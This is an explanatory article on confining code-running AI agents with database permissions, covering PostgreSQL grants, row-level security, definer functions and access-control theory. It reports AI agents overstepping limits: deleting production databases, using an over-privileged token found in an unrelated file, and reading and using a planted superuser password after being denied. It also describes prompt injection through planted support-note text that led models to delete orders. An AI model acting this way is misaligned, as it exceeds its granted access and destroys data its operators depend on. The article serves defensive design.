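# Relational database permissions as containment for AI agents that execute code

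## Where the boundary around an agent can be drawn

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on a person's behalf by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop" (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*), reading each result before choosing the next tool, until it finishes. Many agents have a tool that runs whatever code the model writes. Such an agent can do anything that the computer account running the code can do, so its operators need containment, meaning limits on what the agent can reach or change that hold no matter what it tries to do.

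Operators usually contain an agent in a container or a virtual machine, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A relational database can instead restrict an agent through permissions. The agent acts through a database account, and the database engine, the server program that stores the data and runs commands on it, rejects any operation that nobody has granted to that account. Now that agents write their own database commands, several programmers and database companies argue that this old mechanism is the right way to confine them. A separate and harder question is whether it is stronger than a container or a virtual machine, and whether an auditor can check it more easily.

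### How an agent goes wrong without an intruder

An agent can do harm through simple error, even when nobody has broken into the system. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method for rating the risks of a particular agent deployment, imagine a developer who asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive false notices, and the payment program starts refunding completed transactions. Similar errors have happened in practice. In February 2026, a coding agent working on an infrastructure migration for DataTalks.Club relied on an out-of-date file and deleted the production database together with its automated snapshots. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, report that the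 data was restored a day later from a copy that the cloud provider held internally.

The other cause is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the agent's input as if it were an instruction from its user. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, trace the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which a program mistakes input for part of a database command. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so an email or a web page can also carry instructions. Kaya and colleagues asked small models to summarise five support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction, and some of the models then deleted the shop's cancelled orders. An attacker can do this without a password if they can get text into the model's input.

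Better training makes both failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model acts as its own gatekeeper and refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can still look for the 1 percent it allows. Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found that users approved roughly 93 percent of the agent's permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The company has since put most of its effort into containment.

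### What each wall limits

A relational database keeps data in tables. Each table has named columns and any number of rows, and a column in one table can point to rows in another, as when each order carries the number of a customer. Programs work on the tables by sending statements in SQL (Structured Query Language). A statement describes the result wanted and leaves the steps to the engine:

`SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 42;`

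INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change rows, while CREATE and DROP make and remove tables. A program using a server database such as PostgreSQL, MySQL or Oracle sends statements as text over a connection and never opens the files that store the tables. The database engine parses each statement, checks whether the account has the required privilege (permission for one kind of operation on one kind of object), and either executes the statement or returns an error. SQLite runs inside the program that uses it and has no user accounts, so it cannot provide this kind of containment.

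Containers and virtual machines work lower down. A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel, which gives them access to only part of the machine's files, processes and network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Google's gVisor is an intermediate option that runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the contained code and the host's kernel.

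These boundaries add start-up time. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine. A person notices these delays when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng's own sandbox, built from the Linux kernel's existing restrictions, starts in about 6 milliseconds. Commercial agents use a mix of methods. According to InfoQ (2026), code that Claude runs on Anthropic's website runs in a short-lived gVisor container, whereas Claude Code, on a developer's own machine, uses an operating-system sandbox that allows writes inside the project folder and blocks the network by default.

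A container can allow or block an agent's connection to the database server, but once the connection is allowed, an ordinary container can't block a destructive DROP while letting a harmless SELECT through. Database permissions can do this, but they don't control the files on the agent's machine, the programs the agent starts there or the emails it sends.

Van hamme and colleagues assessed the risks of one deployment, a small booking business whose owner uses the open-source agent OpenClaw with the live PostgreSQL database. They rated the risk that the agent corrupts booking records by mistake at 6 on a scale of 1 to 9. Putting the agent's tools in a Docker container did not lower this risk, because the agent still needed access to the database, but a read-only database account lowered it to 3. Preventing a query heavy enough to stall the booking site required other database settings, such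 as a time limit on each query. They rated the risk of customer data theft at 9. A container without network access stopped the agent's shell from sending data out, but the risk stayed at 9 because the email tool ran outside the container. The scores are expert judgments on a coarse scale, but the reasoning behind them is hard to fault, because each control worked only on the layer where the harm occurred.

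### The case for the database

nico, in *Ask HN*, a January 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, asked how to let an agent run SELECT queries but no INSERT, DELETE or DROP. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about the security of language models, replied that databases like PostgreSQL already have robust permissions. "No need to mess around with regular expressions against SQL queries," he wrote, meaning filters that search a statement for forbidden text patterns, when one can give the agent an account that may only read certain tables. Five months later Willison (2026), in *Running untrusted queries*, reported that PostgreSQL's privileges do hold untrusted queries to SELECT, and that a time limit cancels the expensive ones.

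DoltHub (2026) quotes Andy Pavlo, a database researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who likewise wants accounts to have minimal privileges, especially when nobody is watching the agent. Vendors make bolder claims. CedarDB co-founder Lukas Vogel writes in *Prompts Don't Enforce Business Rules. Databases Do* (2026) that if an agent has access to the bottom of the stack, "permissions have to live at the bottom ...". Oracle (2026) says its latest access rules help keep users to authorized data "regardless of the SQL executed by an agent or application". The title of a SurrealDB article claims that even a jailbroken model, one that someone has prompted into ignoring its safety training, cannot exceed its database permissions.

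Microsoft (2026) argues that using a single engine makes auditing easier. An auditor may ask for proof that one customer cannot read another's data. The operator has to prove this separately for each database that holds the data, so keeping everything in one engine reduces the task to "one policy, one proof, one explanation". All these companies sell databases, which is a reason to discount their confidence, but the underlying idea has academic support. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu treat the move of access control from applications into the database as settled history, and want rules about where an agent's data may flow to move there too.

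Kaya and colleagues ran something close to a direct test of Willison's preference for privileges over text patterns, with mixed results. They wrote 22 typical mistakes and ran them by script on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, both under a least-privilege account and behind a pattern filter. The two protections tied in five of nine classes of mistake, the filter did better in three, and the account did better in one. For example, the filter stopped every update that lacked a condition, while the account stopped none, because the privilege to update a table does not limit how many rows an update can change.

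This is weaker evidence against Willison than it looks. The same people wrote both the filter and the mistakes in the same week, and the bypasses on the filter's own published list defeat it. They also used a database account that could change data. Willison had recommended a read-only account, which would have blocked all of those updates.

### Two designs that the claim runs together

Willison's advice was hard for nico to follow because the database accepted connections only from inside Amazon's cloud. The agent would need either a tunnel into that network or a login on a server there, where it could run the PostgreSQL client. A tunnel can carry SQL and nothing else. A login gives the agent a shell, and the restricted database account then restricts only one of the many things it can do.

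In one design, the agent can act only by sending SQL. Kaya and colleagues built their test agent this way, with one tool for running a statement, one for listing tables and one for reporting to the user. The statements went over the network from a process without a shell. They explain that a shell would have given the agent ways around the database account, since some database clients can start other programs and some servers trust any connection from their own machine. Without a shell, the agent can affect things only through the database engine. The database account can therefore itself contain the agent, and it is reasonable to ask whether it does so better than a container would.

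The booking business uses the other design, which combines general code with a restricted account. OpenClaw started the PostgreSQL client from a shell, in a folder that also held source code and a file of production passwords. Here a container has to confine the code, and the account limits what the code can do to the data. This supports the smaller claim that a restricted account prevents damage a container cannot, but it gives no reason to do without the container.

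The restricted account also offers no protection once the agent finds credentials with broader access. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential mismatch, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Agents without a shell can do something similar. Kaya and colleagues left the password of a superuser, an account that bypasses the engine's permission checks, in an ordinary application table. Agents on least-privilege accounts read and used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the engine had denied them a request. The remedy is to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach, since, as Willison (2026) observes, nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox that never contained it.

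Much of the apparent disagreement about databases and containers comes from mixing up these designs. Willison, who recommends database accounts for protecting data, also says a sandbox is the only safe way to run agents that might be attacked. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls role-based access control, in which permissions belong to named accounts or groups, insufficient for agents, and recommends isolation by the operating system. But both systems tested let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, so the paper's objection is a good one against relying on roles alone to confine code but does not apply to an agent that can only run SQL.

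The strongest form of the claim therefore concerns the SQL-only design. An agent that can act only through a restricted database account cannot read or change anything beyond that account's grants, whatever SQL it writes and whatever led it to write it. An auditor can read the grants as a finite list and later check the agent's statements against the engine's log. The claim is that the database is better than a container or a virtual machine on both counts. Willison, Vogel and Oracle make a somewhat weaker claim, comparing the database with pattern filters, prompts and application code, which are all easier to improve on than a container.

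### Five questions for judging the claim

"Stronger" and "easier to audit" are too vague to test, so it helps to ask first what the agent can reach. For a database account, this includes the tables and whatever the engine can access on the account's behalf. For a container, it includes files, network addresses and the shared kernel. Harm can also occur within what the agent is allowed to reach. Several people in the Hacker News thread objected to read-only access because, they said, everything an agent reads goes to the company running the model. Cockroach Labs, another database vendor, lists three security incidents involving connected AI systems and concedes that database isolation alone would not have prevented them.

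How exactly can someone state the limit? *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) gives a compact answer for databases. Let *T* be the set of tables, *C* the set of columns and *O* the set of operations. The policy for a role *r*, that is, for a named account or group of accounts, is then a set of triples:

Π<sub>r</sub> ⊆ *T* × *C* × *O*

A role that may only read order totals has a policy with one member, (orders, total, SELECT). A program can compare two such policies member by member. Sometimes permissions must depend on the row as well as the column. In Oracle's example, a manager may change the salaries of direct reports but nobody else's. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that the right privileges for an agent also depend on a task the user has yet to type. An administrator who sets privileges before then has to guess which ones the agent will need, even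 if the notation is exact.

Engines, kernels and hypervisors all have bugs, and administrators misconfigure all of them, so any of these boundaries can fail. Design documents are little help in estimating how often, since they tend to assume that the boundary holds. Wang and Zheng, for example, trust the host kernel and exclude side channels, which are leaks through a system's timing or other behaviour. Only vulnerability records, experiments and incidents can show how often boundaries fail.

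Microsoft's "one proof" concerns the rules, which an auditor can read before anything has happened. Good rules do not guarantee a good log of what the agent did. Oracle notes that applications often share one powerful account, so all activity appears to come from the same source and the log cannot show which person or agent was behind it.

The last consideration is what work the agent can still do, since an account without any privileges is safe but useless. One participant in the Hacker News thread, whose company sells disposable database copies for agents, complained that read-only accounts suit an assistant that answers questions but not one that has to change data. For accounts that could still write, Kaya and colleagues found a modest drop in success on simple control tasks, at most nine percentage points. However, on three of their nine engines the models failed most of these tasks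 even with full privileges, so a loss there would have been hard to detect. All of these were database tasks, and an agent that has to install a package or run a test suite could not do so with SQL alone.

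## How a relational database decides what a session may do

A restricted account contains an agent only if its permissions can express what the agent may do and the engine checks them on every statement. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent for customer support in its northern region. The agent's only tool sends SQL to a PostgreSQL database. The agent may read its region's tickets and write draft replies, which a person checks before sending. It may not see card data, and it may refund at most 50 pounds on an order.

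The shop keeps this data in three tables. `tickets` holds each ticket's number, region, customer, subject and status. `draft_replies` holds a ticket number and the text of a reply. `orders` holds each order's number, region, customer, total, refunded amount and payment card number. A role called `shop_owner`, which the agent cannot use, owns all three tables.

### From login to commit

When the agent's program connects to the database, it names a role, and the session runs under that role. A configuration file on the server, `pg_hba.conf`, lists which roles may connect, from which addresses, and what proof of identity they must give, such as a password. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* for version 19, which came out in November 2026, the server now warns after a login with an MD5 password. It no longer supports RADIUS, an older login protocol, because the only form PostgreSQL ever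 supported was "unfixably insecure".

The role also needs the CONNECT privilege on the database, according to *Privileges*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual republished by Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL company. Once the session is open, the server treats every statement in it as coming from that role. It can't distinguish a statement that serves the user's request from one that a planted instruction produced, but it applies the same limits to both.

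When a statement arrives, the engine parses it and looks up the names in it. It then replaces each view, a stored query that other queries can use like a table, with the query behind it. According to *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL*, an article from the database consultancy CYBERTEC, this replacement happens before the optimizer picks an efficient way to compute the answer. The engine adds row-level rules to the query at the same stage. Before reading any rows, it checks for the necessary privilege on every table and column involved, and it rejects the whole statement if any privilege is missing. Otherwise, it runs the statement and tests rows against the row-level rules as it goes.

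Changes happen inside a transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. COMMIT makes the changes permanent and ROLLBACK discards them. A rollback can undo an agent's mistake only if someone notices it before the commit, and an agent that writes its own SQL can send COMMIT itself.

### Privileges only add up

An administrator could set up the support agent's account like this:

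```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent;
CREATE ROLE agent_north LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 3;
GRANT support_agent TO agent_north;

REVOKE CONNECT, TEMPORARY ON DATABASE shopdb FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shopdb TO support_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO support_agent;

GRANT SELECT ON shop.tickets TO support_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON shop.draft_replies TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, region, customer, total, refunded)
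    ON shop.orders TO support_agent;
```

PostgreSQL uses roles for both users and groups. Here `support_agent` is a group that holds the privileges, and `agent_north` is the account that logs in. A schema is a named container for tables and functions, and USAGE lets a role look up objects in it. The last grant lists five columns of `orders` and leaves out `card_number`. That column needs no explicit denial, because a new role starts without any privileges on tables.

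PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, the manual page for the command, defines what a role holds as a sum. Write *G*(*x*) for the privileges that someone has granted directly to *x*, and *M*(*r*) for the groups to which role *r* belongs, directly or through other groups. PUBLIC stands for every role on the server, including roles that don't exist yet. The policy of role *r* is then

Π<sub>r</sub> = *G*(*r*) ∪ *G*(PUBLIC) ∪ ⋃<sub>m ∈ M(r)</sub> *G*(*m*)

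This formula only adds privileges, so revoking one grant does not cancel another. If the administrator had granted SELECT on the whole `orders` table and then revoked it for `card_number`, the agent could still read card numbers, because revoking a privilege on one column leaves the table grant in place. Likewise, revoking a privilege from `agent_north` does not block access if the role also gets that privilege from PUBLIC.

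By default, PUBLIC has no privileges on tables, columns or schemas, but it allows every role to connect to every database on the server, create temporary tables there and execute any function. The REVOKE line above removes the first two of these privileges for this database. An administrator can also remove the default execute privilege on functions that a given role creates in future. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, however, that command has no effect if it is limited to a single schema, because settings for a schema can only add to the global ones.

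Group membership can also hide privileges. A member normally uses a group's privileges automatically, which PostgreSQL calls inheritance. An administrator can switch inheritance off, but PostgreSQL's *Role Membership* explains that the session may still be able to take on the group's identity with the command SET ROLE, unless the administrator has switched that off separately. Superuser status is never inherited, but a session that is allowed to switch to a superuser role gains it by switching. For containment, *M*(*r*) therefore has to include every role the session can switch to.

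Whoever creates a table normally owns it. Only the owner, members of the owning role and superusers may alter or drop it, and this right cannot be granted or revoked. Owners who revoke their own privileges can also grant them back. An agent that logs in with the account that created the shop's tables has all of these powers, whatever grants an administrator writes, so neither `agent_north` nor `support_agent` should own anything.

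An auditor can list the grants with a short command. For `tickets`, the output would include the entry `support_agent=r/shop_owner`, meaning that `shop_owner` gave `support_agent` the privilege to read. A blank entry means that the defaults apply, not that nobody has access. For example, the defaults let everyone run a function.

### The query sees only the permitted rows

So far the agent can read tickets from every region. Row-level security narrows this with rules called policies, which `shop_owner` attaches to the tables:

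```sql
ALTER TABLE shop.tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE shop.draft_replies ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY north_tickets ON shop.tickets
    FOR SELECT TO agent_north USING (region = 'north');
CREATE POLICY north_orders ON shop.orders
    FOR SELECT TO agent_north USING (region = 'north');
CREATE POLICY north_drafts ON shop.draft_replies
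    FOR INSERT TO agent_north
    WITH CHECK (ticket_id IN (SELECT id FROM shop.tickets));
```

The intended meaning is simple to state. Let *T* be a table, *P*(*T*) the rows of *T* that the policy permits, and *Q* a query. The engine should return

*Q*(*P*(*T*))

which is the answer computed as if the other rows did not exist. If the shop has 900 tickets and 240 are northern, a query that counts the tickets should return 240. Filtering the answer afterwards would not work, because the number 900 has no region to filter on.

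PostgreSQL approximates this by testing the policy on each row before it applies any condition or function from the user's query, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. The exception is functions that a superuser has marked as leakproof, meaning that they reveal nothing about their inputs except through their result. Many simple comparisons are leakproof, so PostgreSQL can still use an index to find ticket 204 quickly and test the policy afterwards. It has to test other conditions after the policy, which can make queries much slower. This protects the contents of hidden rows, but a user might still infer something about them from how long a query takes, according to the manual.

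If a table has row-level security but no policy that applies to a role, the role sees no rows. A new account for the southern region could join `support_agent` and would find `tickets` empty until someone wrote a policy for it. Once policies exist, however, adding another usually widens access. PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* distinguishes permissive policies, the default, from restrictive ones. With permissive policies *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>m</sub> and restrictive policies *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub>, a role may see row *t* when

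(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) ∨ … ∨ *p*<sub>m</sub>(*t*)) ∧ *r*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) ∧ … ∧ *r*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)

If a colleague adds a permissive policy that shows urgent tickets to everyone, the northern agent will see urgent southern tickets too. A restrictive policy on the region would prevent that.

Policies also govern writes. PostgreSQL tests each new row against the WITH CHECK clause, using the privileges of the user who sent the statement. The subquery in `north_drafts` therefore returns only northern tickets, and the agent can't attach a draft to any other. PostgreSQL ignores row-level security when it verifies that a reference to another table is valid, so an error from that step could reveal whether a hidden ticket exists. The draft policy prevents this by rejecting drafts for both missing and southern tickets.

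Row-level security can limit the damage from an update that is missing its WHERE condition, a mistake that ordinary privileges don't prevent. In trials by Kaya and colleagues, a least-privilege account stopped none of these updates. In an example in the PostgreSQL manual, a user named Alice sends such an update to a table of three accounts, and the engine changes only her row. A row-level policy would not have prevented the mistakes in the trials, but it could have confined them to the rows the account was allowed to change.

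Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass the policies, and so do table owners unless they choose otherwise. TRUNCATE, which empties a table in one step, bypasses them too, so an administrator who grants an agent ALL privileges on a table lets it delete every region's rows. Policies that look up values in another table can also leak data when two transactions overlap. In the manual's example, an administrator lowers a user's clearance and rewrites a secret row in a single transaction. If the user's query is already waiting for that row, it can receive the new text while the policy still tests the old clearance. Locking the clearance record during the check prevents this but is somewhat slower. `north_tickets` avoids the problem because it tests only the row's own region.

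The filtering is also silent, so an agent that counts 240 tickets has no sign that others exist and may report that figure as the whole shop's total. PostgreSQL has a setting, intended for backups, that makes a query fail with an error whenever a policy would remove rows from the result. The setting doesn't bypass the policy, so an agent could safely use it to find out that its answer is partial.

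### Views and functions that lend authority

A view normally reads the tables behind it with its owner's privileges, so a user needs a grant only on the view. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* describes someone who keeps a list of phone numbers and lets an office assistant see the public ones through a view, without access to the list itself. A view meant to hide whole rows also needs the `security_barrier` option. Without it, the optimizer may run a function from the user's query on hidden rows before the view filters them out.

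Borrowed authority can also bypass row-level security. If `shop_owner` created a view of open tickets and granted `support_agent` access to it, the agent would see open tickets from every region, because the engine would apply the row-level rules for the owner, who is exempt. *Add support for security invoker views* (Rasheed, 2022) introduced an option that makes a view use the privileges and policies of whoever queries it.

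Developers still have to remember the option each time they create a view. Chavez (2026), in *Add SECURITY_INVOKER_VIEWS option to CREATE DATABASE*, called it "easy to miss" and proposed a database-wide setting. Laurenz Albe replied that scripts might then produce unexpected permission errors. David G. Johnston preferred changing the default for views but expected it to stay the same. For an agent's account, unexpected errors would be the better risk because they are easier to notice than a view that allows too much access.

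The refund needs a different kind of borrowed authority. A grant of UPDATE on the column `refunded` would let the agent write any amount. A policy could cap the new value, but the usual tool is a definer-rights function, a stored routine that runs with its owner's privileges instead of its caller's. It can contain as many steps and conditions as the refund needs, while the agent itself has no UPDATE privilege:

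```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE FUNCTION shop.refund_north(order_no integer, pounds numeric)
RETURNS void AS $$
BEGIN
    UPDATE shop.orders SET refunded = pounds
    WHERE id = order_no AND region = 'north' AND refunded = 0
      AND pounds > 0 AND pounds <= LEAST(50, total);
    IF NOT FOUND THEN
        RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund refused';
    END IF;
END;
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
   SET search_path = shop, pg_temp;
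REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION shop.refund_north(integer, numeric) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.refund_north(integer, numeric)
    TO agent_north;
COMMIT;
```

The function has to test the region itself, because it runs as `shop_owner` and the policies don't apply to that role. The condition `refunded = 0` prevents the agent from refunding 200 pounds on one order in four steps. The `search_path` line follows the advice in PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*. It fixes where the function looks for tables and makes it search temporary ones last, so a caller can't substitute a temporary table for a real one. Since every role may execute a new function by default, the script revokes that permission before the transaction commits, leaving no moment when anyone else could call the function.

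The engine guarantees that only `agent_north` and roles with greater authority can call this function, but not that the function implements the shop's policy. The limit applies to each order and nothing adds up the day's total, so with 40 eligible orders the agent could refund 2,000 pounds. An auditor has to read the function's code as well as the grants to find out how much money the agent can refund.

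PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that functions, triggers (routines that run when a table changes) and row-level policies all let one user put code on the server that another user may run unintentionally. If the agent could create functions, an administrator might later run one by accident, with administrator privileges. The manual's strongest recommendation is to tightly control who can create objects, and the support agent has no privilege to create any in the shop's schema.

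### Five statements

Suppose order 118 is a northern order for 60 pounds with no refund yet, and ticket 731 is southern. The agent sends five statements, each in its own transaction.

| Statement | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT id, subject FROM shop.tickets;` | Allowed, northern tickets only | The role may read the table, and the policy removes other regions' rows |
| `SELECT card_number FROM shop.orders WHERE id = 118;` | Refused | The grant on `orders` leaves out this column |
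| `INSERT INTO shop.draft_replies (ticket_id, body) VALUES (731, 'Your parcel left on Monday.');` | Refused | The role may insert drafts, but the policy finds no visible ticket 731 |
| `UPDATE shop.orders SET refunded = 35 WHERE id = 118;` | Refused | The role has no UPDATE privilege on the table |
| `SELECT shop.refund_north(118, 35);` | Allowed | The role may execute the function, and the refund meets its conditions |

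The last two statements attempt the same change to the same row, but the engine allows it only through the function, which would have refused 80 pounds. The error for the card number query may confuse an agent, because PostgreSQL reports a lack of permission for the table `orders` and doesn't name the column. `SELECT * FROM shop.orders` fails with the same message, although the agent may read five of the six columns. Listing the permitted columns in the agent's instructions would prevent some failed attempts, but the database enforces the limits whether or not the agent reads the list.

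### Limits that the session can lift

Administrators can also restrict an account through settings, but the agent can override some of them. It cannot change `CONNECTION LIMIT 3`, because it has no right to alter that attribute of its role. An administrator can also give the role a default time limit for each statement, which PostgreSQL calls `statement_timeout`, but any session may change its own value. PostgreSQL's privilege for changing settings does not prevent this, because it matters only for settings that would otherwise require a superuser. The time limit will stop a heavy query that the agent writes by accident. If the agent changes the limit, another program has to watch from its own session and cancel statements that run too long.

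Read-only transactions have the same weakness. PostgreSQL rejects ordinary changes to data in this mode, and an administrator can make it the default for a role, but the session can start its next transaction in read-write mode. Until version 19, a read-only transaction could also change rows on another server through `postgres_fdw`, an extension that makes remote tables look local. A role without write privileges is therefore a better boundary than a role that starts in read-only mode.

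Row-level policies can have the same problem. Some web applications store the current customer or region in a session setting that their policies read. This works while only the application writes SQL, but an agent that writes its own could change the setting to a different region. The northern agent's policies avoid this by depending on its role instead.

### The same rules from outside the database

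All five statements travel over one connection, so a container that permits the connection permits them all. Its rules cannot refer to a region, a card number or a sum of 50 pounds. A program between the agent and the database could inspect each statement, but it would have to work out which rows the statement affects, and the database engine already does that.

A container can also enforce part of the shop's policy if the shop copies the northern tickets, without card data, into a separate database and gives the agent's container access to nothing else. The copy would satisfy *Q*(*P*(*T*)) exactly, because it would not contain the hidden rows. For a support agent that only answers questions, this may well be the stronger design. But the copy soon goes out of date, and the shop's agent still needs a controlled way to write drafts and refunds to the live database.

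The grants don't restrict what the agent does outside the database, whether through an email tool, a shell or an open network connection. Some features of the engine can access the server's files and programs, although PostgreSQL reserves these for specially privileged roles. Even within its grants, the agent could copy one northern customer's complaint into a draft reply to another, and the person who checks the drafts has to catch that.

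### How far the example carries to other engines

The phrase "database permissions" covers very different systems. The main differences for the support agent are these:

| Engine | Accounts and roles | Row-level rules | Default authority of a stored routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Roles serve as both users and groups; grants only add | Policies on tables; owners exempt by default, superusers always | The caller's |
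| Oracle | Separate users and roles | A function supplies a condition, which the engine adds to the query | The owner's |
| SQL Server | Logins for the server, users and roles for each database; has a DENY command | Policies on tables, which also filter administrators' queries | The caller's, but without checks on tables that have the same owner |
| MySQL | Accounts that combine a user name and a host; roles since version 8.0 | None built in; views can filter rows | The definer's |
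| SQLite | None | None | No stored routines |

Unlike PostgreSQL, SQL Server has a DENY statement that can block access a grant would otherwise allow. If an administrator denies a group access to a table, a member can't regain it through a grant to another group. SQL Server also applies its row-level policies to the table's owner and to administrators, although anyone with enough authority can switch the policies off.

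Oracle can express the whole example, but with different features. Its traditional row-level feature, Virtual Private Database, calls a function that returns a SQL condition, which the engine adds to the query. An auditor has to work out what the function will return for each session, which is harder than reading `region = 'north'`. Oracle's ordinary SELECT grant covers a whole table, so hiding card numbers requires a view or another feature.

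In MySQL, the shop would create a view that contains only northern tickets and give the agent access to the view but not to the table. This can produce the same results, but the restriction applies only to queries made through the view. A later grant on the table would expose every region, whereas in PostgreSQL the policy would still apply. Stored routines in Oracle and MySQL also run with their owner's or definer's privileges by default, so a routine that is harmless in PostgreSQL may give its callers extra privileges after a move to either engine.

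SQLite has no accounts, but the program that embeds it can open the database file in read-only mode, or register a function that approves or refuses access to each table and column as SQLite prepares a statement. These checks can restrict an agent that only sends SQL through that program, but an agent with a shell can bypass them by opening the file directly, unless the operating system's file permissions, a container or a virtual machine prevents it.

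## What the theory of access control promises and what it rules out

The support agent's grants restrict it only as well as the database engine enforces them. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and researchers began asking what makes such an enforcer trustworthy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives a specialist panel's answer. The panel worried most about a user with a legitimate account who writes programs to get around the machine's controls. An agent that writes its own code is in much the same position.

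### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. An access matrix can represent this list, with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. Database grants form such a matrix, with roles as its rows. The reference monitor must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

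Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but to read and write files, programs needed the operating system, which did most of its work with the memory check switched off. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it. Even if they had failed, that would not have shown that the system was secure.

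The report was more hopeful about databases. It judged that existing computers could support a secure query system, as long as the system checked every reference to the data and its users could only send queries. That is close to the SQL-only design for an agent. PostgreSQL does not quite meet the second requirement by default, since any role may run short programs in its built-in procedural language unless an administrator revokes the privilege. These programs pass through the same permission checks, but they let an agent use much more of the database engine than simple queries would.

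Today's boundaries all exempt some code from the checks that the three conditions require. A database engine checks privileges on every statement, but superusers skip the check, and table owners normally skip the row-level rules. Under Anderson's rule, any program that runs with the check suspended counts as part of the security mechanism. The shop's refund function runs with its owner's privileges, so it is part of that mechanism, and whoever certifies the boundary has to verify it too. A kernel checks the requests of ordinary programs, but its own code, including device drivers, runs unchecked, much as in GCOS III. A hypervisor controls a virtual machine's access to the real hardware, but its own code is also exempt.

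Resistance to tampering is hardest to compare. An agent that only sends SQL can reach the database engine's code only through statements, while code in a container makes requests directly to the shared kernel. Code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. But in PostgreSQL, the parser, the optimizer and the permission check run in one process that can read every table, so a memory error in any of them could bypass the check. The engine also depends on the kernel beneath it, because anyone who controls that kernel can read the database's files.

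The engine and the shared kernel both fail the size requirement. PostgreSQL has more than a million lines of code and the Linux kernel has tens of millions, though no single machine runs all of them. Hypervisors can be much smaller. The seL4 kernel, which can host virtual machines, has about 10,000 lines and a computer-checked proof that its code matches its specification. But KVM, a common hypervisor, is part of the Linux kernel.

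A small hypervisor therefore comes closest to the 1972 ideal, but its matrix covers memory, disks and network cards, so it can't express a rule about refunds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with agents that operate a web browser. Rules about the messages sent to the website can capture what the user wants to prevent, unlike rules about clicks and keystrokes. SQL lets the shop write rules about tickets and orders, but the shop then has to trust a much larger mechanism.

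### Granting and revoking

The access matrix described so far is fixed, but in most databases users can change it by granting privileges to one another. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) specifies how granting should work in System R, IBM's experimental relational database. The creator of a table holds every privilege on it and may grant any of them to others. A recipient may pass a privilege on only if it was granted with the grant option.

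Revocation is harder, because the recipient may already have passed the privilege on. Griffiths and Wade define the result by imagining a different past: after a revocation, the privileges should be as if the revoked grant had never happened. Suppose `shop_owner` and three employees make these grants of the privilege to read `tickets`:

| Time | From | To | With grant option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | `shop_owner` | `ana` | Yes |
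| 15 | `shop_owner` | `ben` | Yes |
| 20 | `ana` | `carla` | Yes |
| 25 | `carla` | `agent_south` | No |
| 30 | `ben` | `carla` | Yes |

At time 35, `ana` revokes her grant to `carla`, who can still read the table because of the grant from `ben`. The agent loses access, however, because without the grant from `ana`, `carla` would have had nothing to pass on at time 25. System R finds the earliest grantable privilege that `carla` still holds, from time 30, and revokes everything she granted before then. It then does the same for each person who lost a privilege. Comparing times also prevents two users from keeping a revoked privilege alive by granting it to each other in a circle.

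*The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of its day, but details differ. PostgreSQL doesn't record when a grant happened, so in this example the agent would keep its access through the grant option that `carla` still holds from `ben`. An operator who revokes a colleague's privilege to cut off an agent should therefore check the agent's own entry afterwards. System R checked each table once per transaction, so a revocation took effect only when the user's current transaction ended. Revocation also can't take back data that the agent has already read.

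### Can anyone predict where a privilege will end up?

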